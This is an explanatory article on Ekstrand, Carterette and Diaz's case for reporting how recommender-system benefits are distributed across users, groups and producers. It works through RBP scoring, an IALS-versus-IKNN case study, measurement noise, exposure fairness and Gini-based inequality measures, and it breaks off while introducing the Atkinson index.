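# Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz on reporting how recommender benefits are distributed

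## How recommenders are scored, and what an average hides

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through and shows them to a particular person. Streaming services use recommenders for films and songs, shops for products, and news sites for articles. Most work from records of what this person watched or bought and what people with similar records went on to choose. The output is usually a ranked list with the most promising item first.

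To decide whether a new recommender is better than the one it would replace, researchers mostly compare the two systems' average scores. In *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023) argue that an evaluation should also show how the benefit is distributed among users, items and the people who make the items, and how much the result depends on chance and on the experimenter's assumptions.

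### An ordinary evaluation

A company with live users can run an A/B test, which gives some users the old system and others the new one, and count clicks or purchases. Most academics have no live users, so they test offline, on logs of past behavior. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) surveys systems that try to match the mix of a user's tastes. Of the studies it covers, 88% used offline evaluation, 8% ran user studies, and only one paper reported an online experiment.

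The offline method comes from research on search engines. In the 1960s Cyril Cleverdon's Cranfield experiments compared ways of indexing research papers by how well keyword searches found the relevant ones, and in the 1990s TREC, a series of evaluation workshops, made the approach standard. For a recommender, the experimenter starts with a log of which users chose which items, hides some of each test user's choices (the held-out items), trains the system on the rest, and has it produce a ranked list for every test user. A metric, which is a formula for scoring a list, gives credit for each held-out item in the list, and many metrics give more credit for items nearer the top. The experimenter averages the scores over all test users and, when comparing two systems, may finish with a significance test, which estimates how often a difference this large would occur by luck if the systems were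 equally good on average. *Evaluating Recommenders with Distributions*, the slides of a 2021 talk by Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz, sets out the same routine in four steps, with an asterisk on the significance test. The note beneath begins "Or don't", and refers to a paper by Ngozi Ihemelandu and Ekstrand on how often recommender researchers leave the test out.

The average is a point estimate, a single number that stands for the system's quality. The individual scores behind it are an imperfect measure of utility, the benefit each person gets from the system's output. Recommending a film that a user would have loved but never came across counts as a miss, because the film is not in the log. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, a 2025 critique of the field, Said, Pera and Ekstrand call this a long-standing limitation. In their view, the test rewards recommending what users already found,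 although a recommender is meant to find them something better.

### Scoring one list by hand

According to *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026), researchers most often report recall and nDCG. Recall is the share of held-out items that appear in the list. nDCG gives less credit to items further down the list and compares the total with the best achievable. Ekstrand and colleagues mainly use a third metric, rank-biased precision (RBP), because its model of how users browse also lets them measure the attention that items receive.

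Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel introduced RBP in 2008. As Moffat, Bailey and colleagues (2015), in *INST*, explain it, the metric assumes a user who always looks at the first item and who, after each item, goes on to the next with a fixed probability. That probability is the patience parameter, written γ. The score of a list is

$$\mathrm{RBP} = (1-\gamma)\sum_{i} r_i\,\gamma^{\,i-1}$$

where r_i is 1 if the item in position i is one of the user's held-out items and 0 if it is not.

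With a patience of 0.8, the value that Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz use, the first five positions carry weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128, 0.102 and 0.082. If a system returns five films, and the second and fifth are ones the user really chose, the score is 0.16 + 0.082, or about 0.242. RBP is a rate, so the imagined user finds roughly one good film for every four they look at.

A rival system that puts one chosen film at the top and nothing useful below it scores 0.2 and loses to the first list. If patience is lowered to 0.5, so that half of the remaining users stop after each item, the weights become 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The first list then scores 0.281 and the rival 0.5. The order reverses only because the experimenter changed a guess about how far down a list people read.

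RBP scores for recommenders tend to look dismal, and part of the reason is arithmetic. A user with five held-out items can give a system at most 0.672 at a patience of 0.8, even if all five fill the top of the list. The documentation of LensKit, the open-source toolkit that Ekstrand maintains, warns about this ceiling. (The formula in the 2023 paper has i as the exponent where the one above has i − 1. Counting positions from one, that would cut every score by a fifth, but the program code of LensKit gives the top item its full weight, as Moffat and Zobel intended.)

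### From workshop talk to journal paper

The three authors have first-hand experience of how recommenders are scored. Ekstrand is an information scientist at Drexel University and was previously at Boise State. Carterette moved from the University of Delaware to Spotify, where he has led research on search and recommendation, and he has helped organise a dozen TREC evaluation tasks. Diaz works on information retrieval at Carnegie Mellon University and Google.

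Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz first argued for reporting how recommender benefits are distributed in September 2021 at PERSPECTIVES, an evaluation workshop at RecSys, the field's main conference. Zangerle, Bauer and Said (2021) record in *Report on the 1st Workshop on the Perspectives on the Evaluation* that the talk led straight into a general discussion of good and bad practice. The journal version appeared online in August 2023 and in a 2024 issue of *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems*. It adds a worked case study, a long list of sources of uncertainty, and one criticism of standard practice that was not in the workshop slides.

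### What the mean does well, and two cases where it misleads

Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz grant that the mean allows unambiguous comparison, because you can rank any number of systems by it and pick the top one. They also grant that it reflects the centre of the measurements, and that over many users its sampling error follows a bell curve if the scores are reasonably well behaved, which makes confidence intervals and t-tests easy. They recommend that researchers keep reporting it, as one summary among several and so that new results remain comparable with old ones.

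Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz object to judging recommenders by the mean alone, or by the mean plus a significance test. Two made-up cases with ten users each show why.

In one example, system A gives each of ten users a score of 0.5, while system B gives five users 0.9 and the other five 0.1. Both means are 0.5, so a significance test on the means would show no difference between them. Yet A is mediocre for everyone, while B serves half its users very well and is close to useless for the rest.

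In the second case, a new system replaces an old one. All ten users start at 0.5. Under the new system, three rise to 1.0 and seven fall to 0.4. The mean rises from 0.5 to 0.58, so the usual procedure favours the replacement, although seven users in ten are worse off. A significance test does not help either, because it only tests whether the average gain is real, which it is here. With a hundred users in the same proportions, a paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.005, which most researchers would take as strong evidence for the new system.

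The new system is not necessarily worse. The three winners gain 1.5 points in total and the seven losers lose 0.7, so someone who cares only about total benefit should switch. The mean is the right statistic for that person if a point of score is worth the same to every user, which is a large assumption. Someone who objects to leaving most users with a worse service may refuse to switch. Both need to know about this trade-off, which the rise in the mean from 0.5 to 0.58 does not show.

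### Six limitations

Ekstrand and colleagues list six things wrong with comparing systems by their means:

1. It takes one perspective, that of the user reading the list. Musicians, authors and sellers, whose living may depend on appearing in it, get no score.
2. It generally relies on one metric. Researchers who report several rarely have a principled way to weigh one against another.
3. It treats users as interchangeable, with a single model of behaviour for all of them, as if everyone had a patience of 0.8.
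4. It treats the experiment as certain, when there is randomness, ambiguity and plain arbitrariness at many points in it. This is the complaint that the 2021 slides lacked.
5. It collapses varied experiences into one measurement, which is what happened to the ten users above.
6. It collapses time into a snapshot, either one day's measurement or an average over a period.

Some of these problems would remain if the mean were replaced with a median, or with a full chart of every user's score. The evaluation would still leave out producers and cover only one moment in time. The list is therefore better read as a case against the whole evaluation routine, of which taking the mean is the last step. The slides and the paper both connect these problems by remarking that there is no such thing as an "average user". A system's mean score may match no actual person's experience, as with system B, whose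 mean is 0.5 although no user scores anywhere near that.

Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz also connect the mean to "leaderboard chasing", the habit of treating research as a contest to post the highest number on a standard dataset. They suggest that because means are so easy to compare, researchers can easily raise one without understanding the data or the people behind it. They say only that this "could be seen as" a consequence, and they do not test it. Later figures are consistent with the suggestion. Said and colleagues cite a review of research on recommender evaluation from 2017 to 2022 in which 32% of papers used a single metric and over 70% used three or fewer, and they add that most studies report one run with no estimate of its variability. This shows that reporting is narrow but not that the mean is to blame, since a leaderboard that ranked systems by the score of their worst-served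 users would be just as easy to chase.

Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz would keep competitions. They credit the RecSys Challenge, the annual contest of the RecSys conference, with giving new research groups a way into the field. They would like to see more contests that score entries on several criteria, as the 2021 edition did when it included a fairness objective.

### Three kinds of distribution

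If one number is too little, the information it leaves out should go beside it. Ekstrand and colleagues sort that information into three classes by how the usual procedure loses it.

A sample distribution is the spread of results over individual users, requests or repeated runs of the experiment. System B's split between 0.9 and 0.1 is an example. The point estimate hides this split, but plots or a few extra statistics would show it.

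A subgroup distribution shows how scores vary across groups, such as users by gender or films by genre, and it is lost when the experimenter pools the groups. Suppose the five users whom system B serves badly are all women. The sample distribution would look the same if they were five random users, but Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz see a significant difference in social impact between low scores that fall at random and those that fall on people whom technology already serves poorly.

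A stakeholder distribution covers a group of affected parties that the evaluation left out. Producers are the main example, and they care about exposure, the attention their items can expect from users. Analyzing the users' scores more carefully won't recover this information, because the experimenter never computed it.

### Where the spread comes from

Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz see two sorts of uncertainty behind these distributions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, such as which users land in the test set. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The patience parameter is an example, since real people have browsing habits that the experimenter doesn't know. The distinction is useful because the two need different treatment. An experimenter can deal with chance by repeating the experiment and looking at how much the results vary, but repetition won't correct a wrong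 guess about patience. The experimenter has to try other values or find out how patient users are.

Uncertainty enters at nearly every stage. Randomly dividing a dataset into training and test portions changes both what the system learns and whom it is tested on, and many models also start from random initial settings. Users add uncertainty too, because they can make the same request for different reasons. Someone who opens a film service may want something for the children or something to watch once the children are asleep. A typical metric combines these possibilities into one score.

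The labels that mark items as relevant or not are also uncertain, because human raters disagree and a click may be an accident. The catalogue may be a sample from a larger one, and the tags that users attach to films can be wrong. The algorithm's estimates of what a user likes are uncertain, and some algorithms shuffle their lists on purpose, for instance to share out attention among competing producers. Simulated users add more uncertainty, since results vary from run to run and depend on settings that somebody had to choose. Those settings remain uncertain even when tuning the simulation to real logs makes them more plausible.

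Ekstrand and colleagues count differences between users as aleatoric, on the grounds that users arrive at a system more or less at random. That is reasonable from the operator's side, since nobody knows who will log in next. It is odd from the user's side, because a person whom the system serves badly today may well get the same poor service tomorrow, and not by chance. The researchers acknowledge that one could treat this variation as a separate category and say that their argument would stand either way. That seems right for reporting. The distinction matters more when someone wants to fix the problem, because testing on more users gives a more precise mean but does not improve the service for those who are badly served.

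## The reporting practices, tried on one pair of systems

Ekstrand and colleagues work through a product decision to show what fuller reporting adds. A film service runs IKNN, an item-to-item nearest-neighbour system. IKNN treats two films as similar if the same people chose both, and it recommends films similar to those a user has already chosen. The developers propose to replace it with IALS, a matrix-factorization system, which learns a short list of numbers for every user and every film and recommends the films whose numbers best fit the user's. They want to decide whether to run an A/B test of IALS.

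The data come from MovieLens, a film-rating site whose logs are a standard research dataset. Each of the 1,500 test users has five held-out films, and every system produces a list of 1,000 films per user. A third system, which recommends the most popular films, provides a baseline. The main metric is RBP with a patience of 0.8.

IALS is slightly ahead in the usual comparison, with a mean of 0.061 on the main metric against 0.057 for IKNN. A paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.071, slightly above the customary 0.05 threshold. IALS has a clearer lead on nDCG (0.286 against 0.261), and it puts at least one held-out film in the top ten for 49.5% of users, against 44.8% for IKNN. IKNN leads on mean reciprocal rank, which depends only on how high the first held-out film ranks, but that gap could easily be due to chance. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest that IALS ranks more relevant films fairly high,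 while IKNN may be better at ranking one film very near the top. A developer who relied strictly on the main metric and its p-value would drop IALS, while one who relied on nDCG would test it on live users.

### Plots, percentiles and the bootstrap

The simplest proposed practice is to plot every user's score as a histogram or smoothed curve. Where space is short, a researcher can print a tiny curve for each system in the results table. Ekstrand and colleagues also want researchers to report the median and some percentiles next to the mean, each with a confidence interval.

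Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz use the bootstrap to compute a confidence interval for the median, because the textbook formula for a mean's interval doesn't work for a median. The computer draws 1,500 users at random from the 1,500 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw. Some users turn up two or three times, and about a third don't turn up at all. The computer takes the median of this sample and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The range that holds the middle 95% of those medians is a 95% confidence interval. The resampled medians vary roughly as much as medians from fresh groups of users would, if the test users resemble the wider population.

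| System | Mean RBP | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IALS | 0.061 (0.057–0.065) | 0.000 | 0.021 (0.017–0.027) | 0.173 (0.166–0.185) |
| IKNN | 0.057 (0.053–0.061) | 0.000 | 0.012 (0.009–0.017) | 0.163 (0.160–0.170) |
| Most popular | 0.035 (0.032–0.038) | 0.000 | 0.000 (0.000–0.001) | 0.134 (0.128–0.160) |

The median IALS score is equivalent to a single held-out film in eleventh place, which scores 0.021. The median IKNN score is equivalent to one in thirteenth or fourteenth place. The means are several times higher than the medians because a minority of users with good lists pull them up, and reporting only the means would hide this.

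The 10th percentile is much less useful here. It is 0.000 for all three systems, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.000. The interval is this narrow only because many scores pile up at the bottom of the scale, so it isn't evidence of precision. The values for IALS and IKNN are not exactly zero, since every user had at least one held-out film somewhere in the 1,000, but they round to zero because the first hit comes in 28th place or lower. The share of users with no held-out film in the top twenty separates the systems better. Based on the published hit rates, it is 32% for IALS and 41% for IKNN.

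### Gains and losses for the same users

Percentiles describe each system separately. If the same users have scores under both systems, a researcher can subtract one score from the other for each user and plot the distribution of differences. Lidan Wang and colleagues proposed a similar chart, the "helped-hurt histogram", for search engines in 2012.

Ekstrand and colleagues use two pairs of search engines from TREC-8, the 1999 round of the TREC workshops, to show why the distribution of differences is worth reporting. They compare the engines in each pair across queries instead of users, using average precision, which is higher when relevant documents rank ahead of irrelevant ones. In the first pair, the mean difference is 0.003 and statistically significant, but the differences on individual queries range only from −0.04 to 0.03, so people are unlikely to notice which engine they are using.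 In the second pair, the mean difference is 0.06 and not significant, but the differences on individual queries range from about −0.6 to 0.4, and people would notice the differences at either end of that range.

This happens because the t-test compares the mean difference with its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of queries. With TREC-8's fifty queries, a mean of 0.003 is significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation is below about 0.011, and a mean of 0.06 misses significance only if the standard deviation is above about 0.21. So the tiny difference is significant because it barely varies from query to query. The test is not at fault in either case, since fifty queries can't settle which of the second pair is better on average when the differences vary this much. But it would be a mistake to read "not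 significant" as "no difference to users".

For the film service, the median difference is 0.000037 in favour of IALS. Ekstrand and colleagues conclude that IALS is better for a majority of users, but that about 30% get worse recommendations. The majority claim is true but means very little. A gain of 0.000037 is roughly the credit for one held-out film in fortieth place, and with a patience of 0.8 the imagined user gets that far about once in 6,000 lists. Taken at face value, the median and the 30% figure also imply that about a fifth of users fall between no change and a gain of 0.000037, and it would be odd to count them as beneficiaries.

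Other users' scores change a lot. The published means and p-value imply a standard deviation of about 0.09 for the per-user differences, roughly twenty times the mean gain. The small net improvement from IALS therefore combines much larger gains and losses for some users with no change for a sizeable group.

The median difference is easy to confuse with the difference between the medians, which is 0.009 in the table, more than 200 times as large. Both figures are correct. They can differ because the person in the middle of the IALS ranking is usually not the person in the middle of the IKNN ranking. Only the median difference describes what happens to a typical user after the switch.

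Ekstrand and colleagues seem to be mistaken in citing their summary table as evidence that a system with a higher mean can "actually perform worse for a majority of users". The table doesn't show this, because the three systems rank in the same order by median as by mean. Comparing the systems' medians couldn't establish it anyway, because medians don't show which users gained. The general claim is still right, as in the made-up case where three users gained and seven lost, but the case study isn't an example of it.

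### When different people use the two systems

In an ordinary A/B test, each user sees only one system, so there are no differences to plot. A researcher can still compare the two sets of percentiles, or estimate the chance that a random user of one system is better served than a random user of the other:

$$P(S_1 > S_2) = \sum_x P(S_2 = x)\,P(S_1 > x)$$

Neither method can show which users do worse under the new system. Suppose five of ten users score 0.9 under the old system and the other five score 0.1, and the new system swaps the two groups' scores. The two histograms are identical, although every user's score has changed by 0.8.

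Other formulas measure the distance between two whole distributions. Ekstrand and colleagues doubt that these help much in comparing two systems, because the number is hard to relate to anything a user cares about. They think the formulas are more useful for comparing a system with a target, such as the distribution a perfect system would produce. With five held-out films, a perfect system would give every user an RBP of 0.672, and the mean for IALS is about 9% of that.

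They also want companies to monitor distributions over time, since a steady average can hide a change in who benefits. Vaez Barenji, Parajuli and Ekstrand (2025), in *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time*, did something similar with data from the book site Goodreads. They trained four recommenders on two years of records, tested them on the next two months, and repeated this with successively later windows up to 2017. The systems' ranking stayed mostly the same, but their scores fluctuated and the gap between the best and the worst appeared to widen. The accuracy charts show averages, so a reader can't tell whether the same share of users did badly throughout.

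### How much of the spread is noise

A user's score depends both on how well the system predicts their taste and on which five films the experimenter happened to hide. Hiding five others would change the score without changing the quality of the service. This measurement error affects everything in the case study that concerns individual users.

Take a simpler metric than RBP, the share of a user's held-out films that reach the top twenty. Suppose that each of the five films gets there independently with probability p, which may differ from user to user. The variance of the observed scores X then has two parts:

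$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[\,p(1-p)\,]}{5}$$

Var(p) is the real inequality in how well the system serves people, and the other term is variance due to luck. If p is 0.1 for half the users and 0.3 for the rest, Var(p) is 0.01 and the other term is 0.03, so luck accounts for three quarters of the variance. With twenty held-out films per user, the luck term would shrink to 0.0075, and real differences would account for more than half of the variance.

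Now suppose that p is 0.2 for everyone, so there is no inequality. About 33% of users would still have no held-out film in the top twenty, because 0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33. The figure for IALS in the case study is 32%. Although IALS surely serves some users better than others, this figure alone is not evidence of that.

The same doubt applies to the 30% of users who lose from the switch. If two systems both have a p of 0.2 for every user and place films independently of each other, 34% of users will score lower on the new one even though it serves nobody worse. That share would be reduced by real systems' tendency to rank popular films similarly, but raised by the rarity of exact ties in RBP. The case study therefore can't show how many people IALS would serve worse.

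This noise has little effect on the mean, since it averages out over 1,500 users. But it stretches the tails of the distribution, and the bootstrap doesn't correct for that because it resamples the same noisy scores. Ekstrand and colleagues don't weigh this advantage of the mean, although they do list noisy labels among their sources of uncertainty.

Researchers can reduce the problem by hiding different films from the same users several times and averaging each user's scores. Ekstrand and colleagues also describe a Bayesian model, from Carterette's earlier work on search, that treats each recorded hit as a chance event whose probability depends on how difficult the request is and how good the system is. A model like this can pull extreme scores towards the average when little data supports them. The case study doesn't use it for the users' scores.

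Repeating an evaluation won't correct errors caused by missing data. In *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, Tian and Ekstrand (2020) simulated users whose full preferences they knew, and scored recommenders against both those preferences and the few choices that an ordinary log would contain. In the setting they considered most realistic, modelled on purchases of video games, they compared a perfect recommender with a popularity list. When scored on the logged choices, the perfect recommender had higher recall in only 5% of runs and never had a higher reciprocal rank, although it always had higher precision. Plotting every user's recall would not have helped, because the scores themselves were misleading.

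Noise limits what anyone can say about individual users, but it doesn't justify going back to reporting only the mean. In *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, Bauer, Said and Zangerle's report of a May 2024 seminar with 41 participants, a working group warned that incomplete data often gives many users scores at or near zero. The group still recommended looking at individual differences before replacing a system.

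### Practical objections

These reporting practices may not help a reader who wants to know which system won. Ekstrand and colleagues admit that their approach makes evaluation harder, but reply that deciding whether a system suits a particular purpose is inherently difficult. That is fair, but they leave the rules for making that decision to future research, and someone still has to decide. A company could set its own rule before the test, for instance that the mean must rise and that no more than a certain share of users may lose more than a certain amount.

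Tuning is harder to deal with. For most recommenders, a program tries many combinations of settings and keeps the one with the best score, so it needs a single score to maximize. Ekstrand and colleagues call this a significant challenge and suggest looking for better summary statistics or borrowing methods that optimize several goals at once. In the case study, they leave both systems on LensKit's default settings and argue that tuning wouldn't change the process they are demonstrating. That is true, but results from untuned systems can't establish which algorithm is better.

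The amount of computation needed depends on which distribution a researcher wants. Per-user plots require almost no extra computation, because the experimenter already had to compute every user's score to get the mean. Retraining a system many times requires a lot. Ekstrand and colleagues say that some repetition is necessary for reliable results and that further research should establish which kinds are worth the computation. The seminar's working group proposed weighing the resources needed for a thorough evaluation against the harm a mistake could do. It thought full rigour essential for a health recommender, but less important for systems whose errors only make the service slightly worse.

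Page limits seem the weakest objection. Ekstrand and colleagues would put the main results in the paper and the rest in an appendix or supplement. A small curve in a table also takes no more room than another column of numbers.

Methodologists worry more about fishing for favourable results, and they are right to. Someone who examines enough percentiles and subgroups will find one that favours the new system. With twenty independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. Ekstrand and colleagues reply that a full account is better than a few hand-picked examples, and that researchers should explain why a subgroup matters beyond its improved scores. Full reporting does let readers see how many comparisons there were, but it doesn't reduce the chance of a false positive. The better safeguard is to name the important comparisons in advance.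 *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems*, which published the paper, already offers registered reports for this purpose, in which reviewers judge a study before they see its results.

### Uptake

Few researchers had adopted these practices by 2026. The seminar's working group, which did not include Ekstrand, approvingly cited the case for reporting distributions. It also found that papers generally report only an average over users. A year later, Said and two colleagues, including Ekstrand, wrote that standard practice had changed little since the seminar. They named distributional evaluation as one way to learn when and for whom a new idea works, but this is not independent support because Ekstrand was one of them.

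The evidence from 2026 is indirect, because *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* covers the choice of metrics but not whether anyone plotted the spread. In the papers it surveys, which try to reproduce earlier results, ranking metrics still dominate, and measures of diversity or fairness appear only sporadically. In 29 of those papers, a majority, the researchers didn't report how they had split their data. If researchers often leave that out, they are unlikely to be publishing per-user distributions routinely.

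One exception is *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (Buhayh, McKinnie and Burke, 2025), which simulates a film service whose users can switch to a rival recommender and includes box plots of the benefit to users with mainstream and niche tastes. Box plots were common long before the 2023 paper, though, so their use here doesn't show that the paper changed anyone's habits.

Software could make the practices easier. Ekstrand and colleagues published the code for their case study and hoped for shared templates that would produce the recommended charts. According to LensKit's *Collecting and Aggregating Metrics*, the 2026 version of the toolkit gives researchers a score for every list as well as the overall summary, so they have the data for all the user-level plots. An older LensKit function also reports the median and standard deviation next to the mean, but no percentiles or bootstrap intervals.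 LensKit's *2026 Releases* marks that function as deprecated because the developers now prefer to let people summarize the scores with whatever tools they like. Researchers who want the full set of statistics have to compute it themselves, which takes a few lines of code.

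## Fairness to groups of users and to producers

It matters whether low scores fall at random or on people whom technology already serves poorly, though Ekstrand and colleagues don't spell out why. Someone who gets a poor list by chance will probably get a better one tomorrow, or from another service. If low scores follow gender or age, the same people get poor lists repeatedly, possibly from several services, such as a bookshop and a job site. They may then use these services less and leave fewer records for the systems to learn from. A pattern by group also usually has a cause that developers can look for.

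A user whose list scores 0.1 is equally badly off whatever their gender, which is a good reason to report the spread of scores over individuals as well as over groups.

### Women and men in the case study

In the film-service case study, women get noticeably worse recommendations than men from IKNN, the existing system. IALS, the proposed replacement, closes the gap. Most of its small lead in the overall mean comes from better recommendations for women, and a t-test on the women's improvement gives p = 0.0134. Men's scores do not fall on average. The plot of individual gains and losses suggests that the improvement is fairly even among women, since their whole curve sits slightly to the right of the men's rather than showing large gains for a few women.

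Ekstrand and colleagues treat this as a reason to test IALS on live users, although the overall difference had a p-value of 0.071. But the result for women is one of several comparisons, and they report no correction for multiple tests. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, and there is no agreed rule about which tests to count. The p-value for women rises from 0.0134 to 0.027 if you count only one test for women and one for men, and to 0.094 if you count the test for women and the six p-values that the case study reports for all users.

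The t-test also checks only whether women's scores rose. For the gap to close, they must rise by more than men's, and a researcher could test that directly by comparing the two groups' gains.

Earlier work makes a gender gap under IKNN unsurprising. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In*, ran offline tests on two datasets from different domains and found that recommenders served some demographic groups better than others in both. The differences sometimes tracked group size, but not always, so a shortage of data on small groups can't be the whole explanation. Another team reproduced the analysis with a Bonferroni correction in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) and found lower scores for women and for older users. These differences were partly explained by how much people used the service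 and how popular their choices were. Knowing this helps developers who want to fix the problem, but it doesn't by itself improve recommendations for women with unusual tastes.

A system can raise its mean score while widening such gaps. According to *The demographics of cool* (2017), a forerunner of the 2018 study, several algorithms were more accurate for the dominant groups, which raised the algorithms' overall scores without any added benefit for other users. If 70% of users are men, and each man's score rises by 0.02 while other users' scores stay the same, the mean rises by 0.014.

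### What producers get

None of these scores measures how recommenders treat the people who make the films, and recommenders differ in this too. *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (2018) compared the genders of authors in readers' histories with those in the recommendations based on them. Common algorithms differed in the gender mix of authors they recommended and in how closely it followed the mix in each reader's history.

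To measure what producers receive, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, used the browsing model behind RBP. (Ekstrand and Carterette were in the team.) An item in position i gets exposure γ^(i−1), the chance that the imagined user looks that far down. If the system varies its lists, the item's expected exposure is the average over all the rankings it might show:

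$$e_d = \sum_{\sigma} \pi(\sigma)\,\gamma^{\,\sigma_d-1}$$

Here π(σ) is the probability that the system shows ranking σ, and σ_d is the position of item d in that ranking.

Diaz and colleagues propose that items equally relevant to a request should have equal expected exposure. A fixed list can't achieve this. Suppose two songs are equally relevant and patience is 0.5. In a fixed order, the first song gets an exposure of 1 and the second gets 0.5, every time. If the system tosses a coin to decide the order, each song has an expected exposure of 0.75.

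The ideal policy therefore shuffles the relevant items at the top of the list and everything else below them. If there are m relevant items, each has a target exposure of (1 − γ^m) / (m(1 − γ)), which is 0.75 in the example. A system's loss is the squared distance between its exposures e and the ideal exposures e*:

$$\lVert e-e^*\rVert^2 = \lVert e\rVert^2 - 2\,e\cdot e^* + \lVert e^*\rVert^2$$

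The first term grows as exposure concentrates on fewer items. The second lowers the loss when exposure goes to relevant items, and the third is constant for a given request. If we ignore everything ranked below the two songs, the fixed order has a loss of 0.125 and the coin toss has none.

A system could make the first term tiny by shuffling its whole catalogue, but the recommendations would be useless. When Diaz and colleagues added increasing randomness to existing rankings, exposure became more even but relevance fell. They lost less relevance when they used the system's own relevance scores to decide which items could move up than when they swapped items without regard to those scores.

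The same approach works for groups of producers. A researcher adds up the exposure of each group's items and compares the totals with a target. The target might be the same for every group, match each group's share of the population, or depend on how much relevant material each group has made. Choosing among these targets is an ethical decision.

### Films and genres in the case study

Ekstrand and colleagues add up each film's exposure across the test users and draw a Lorenz curve, a chart that economists use for incomes. You line up the films from least to most exposed and plot the share of all exposure that goes to the bottom 10%, the bottom 20% and so on. Equal exposure would give a straight diagonal, and the curve sags further below it as exposure concentrates on fewer films. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal.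 For N films with exposures x, it also equals

$$G = \frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{q}|x_p-x_q|}{2N\sum_{p} x_p}$$

IALS comes out substantially closer to equality than either IKNN or the list of popular films.

The genre results favour IALS even more strongly. The squared distance between the actual and ideal exposure of genres is 0.0002 for IALS and 0.0684 for IKNN. If the genres' shares add up to 1, moving about 18% of all exposure from one genre to another would produce a squared distance of 0.0684, and moving 1% would produce 0.0002. IALS also comes closer to the mix of genres in the catalogue, a different target that doesn't depend on what users want.

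But these are totals over all users, so they don't show whether the right people saw the films. A service could match the ideal genre shares exactly while showing horror films to people who want romances, and romances to people who want horror. IALS, for example, matches the ideal genre shares almost perfectly, although its mean RBP is far below a perfect system's.

Diaz and colleagues measured exposure separately for each request partly to avoid this problem. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) keeps expected exposure in a table with a row for every user and a column for every item, which preserves information about who is likely to see what.

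In offline tests, the ideal policy also has the same gaps as the log. A good film that hardly anyone discovered has a target close to zero, so a system can match the ideal while keeping that film hidden.

### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

A company can't compare women with men if it doesn't know its users' gender. Many companies lack such data because collecting it is expensive, intrusive or, for some uses, illegal. They could guess people's gender or race from other information, but the guesses may be less accurate for some groups than for others, and people may not want a company to make them. The Gini coefficient needs no demographic data, so companies could use it instead if a fall in overall inequality also meant smaller gaps between groups.

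In *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2021) at Twitter applied this kind of measure to more than 100 million authors. They counted how often readers saw, liked, shared or otherwise engaged with each author's posts in August 2021. The Gini coefficient was above 0.95 for every type of engagement, and the top 1% of authors received over 70% of each type. Much of this inequality would exist under any algorithm, because some authors are far more popular than others.

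The comparisons between different parts of the algorithm are more useful. Views were more unequal for posts that Twitter recommended from strangers than for posts by people the reader followed, and the difference was largest among authors with few followers. An engineer could act on that without knowing anyone's race or gender. But Lazovich and colleagues warn that inequality measures can't replace comparisons between groups.

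Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) show why in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, using an example of six people in two groups. Amounts of 10, 20 and 30 in one group and 40, 50 and 50 in the other reproduce their results. The Gini coefficient is 0.25, and the group averages are 20 and 46.7. If the person with 10 swaps groups with someone who has 50, both averages become 33.3, but the Gini coefficient is still 0.25. If the better-off people instead give something to the worse-off people within each original group, the Gini coefficient can fall to 0.21 while the gap between the group averages stays at 26.7.

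Data are needed to tell whether the two measures move together in practice. Ghosh and colleagues studied about 175,000 American Twitter users whose accounts other researchers had matched to voter records. For each day of 2021, they calculated the Gini coefficient of likes and retweets per author and two measures of the gaps between groups. One is the average distance between each group's mean and the average of all the group means. The other, a worst-case measure, compares the lowest group mean with the highest.

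| Grouping | Correlation of Gini with average gap | Correlation of Gini with worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Race | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Political affiliation | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that inequality measures may be a useful proxy for average gaps. They also say that the Gini coefficient is uncorrelated with political differences, but this is true only for the worst-case measure of those differences. Its correlation with the average political gap is as high as the one for race.

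Even the higher correlations are weak support for using the proxy. They show that the measures rose and fell on the same days, but not that changing the algorithm to lower one would lower the other. Viral posts may explain part of the pattern. When a few authors get far more engagement than usual, the Gini coefficient rises, and the group averages also move apart because those authors raise the averages of their own groups. The average gap is particularly sensitive to this because Ghosh and colleagues measure it in raw likes and retweets, whereas the worst-case gap is a ratio and has lower correlations. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments such as A/B tests could establish cause and effect.

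A company without demographic data can reasonably use overall inequality as a warning sign, but low overall inequality doesn't show that its service treats women and men equally well.

### Levelling down

The Gini coefficient can also rise when a new system helps some users and hurts none, a problem philosophers know from debates about equality. If three users all score 0.5 and a new system raises one of them to 0.6 while the others stay the same, the coefficient rises from 0 to about 0.04. Anyone who judged the systems by that number alone would reject the new one. They would also approve of making the best-served users worse off until everyone was equal.

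LinkedIn's researchers used a measure that offers a way out. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Experimentation*, calculate the Atkinson index, another measure of inequality from economics, for the users in each arm of an A/B test:

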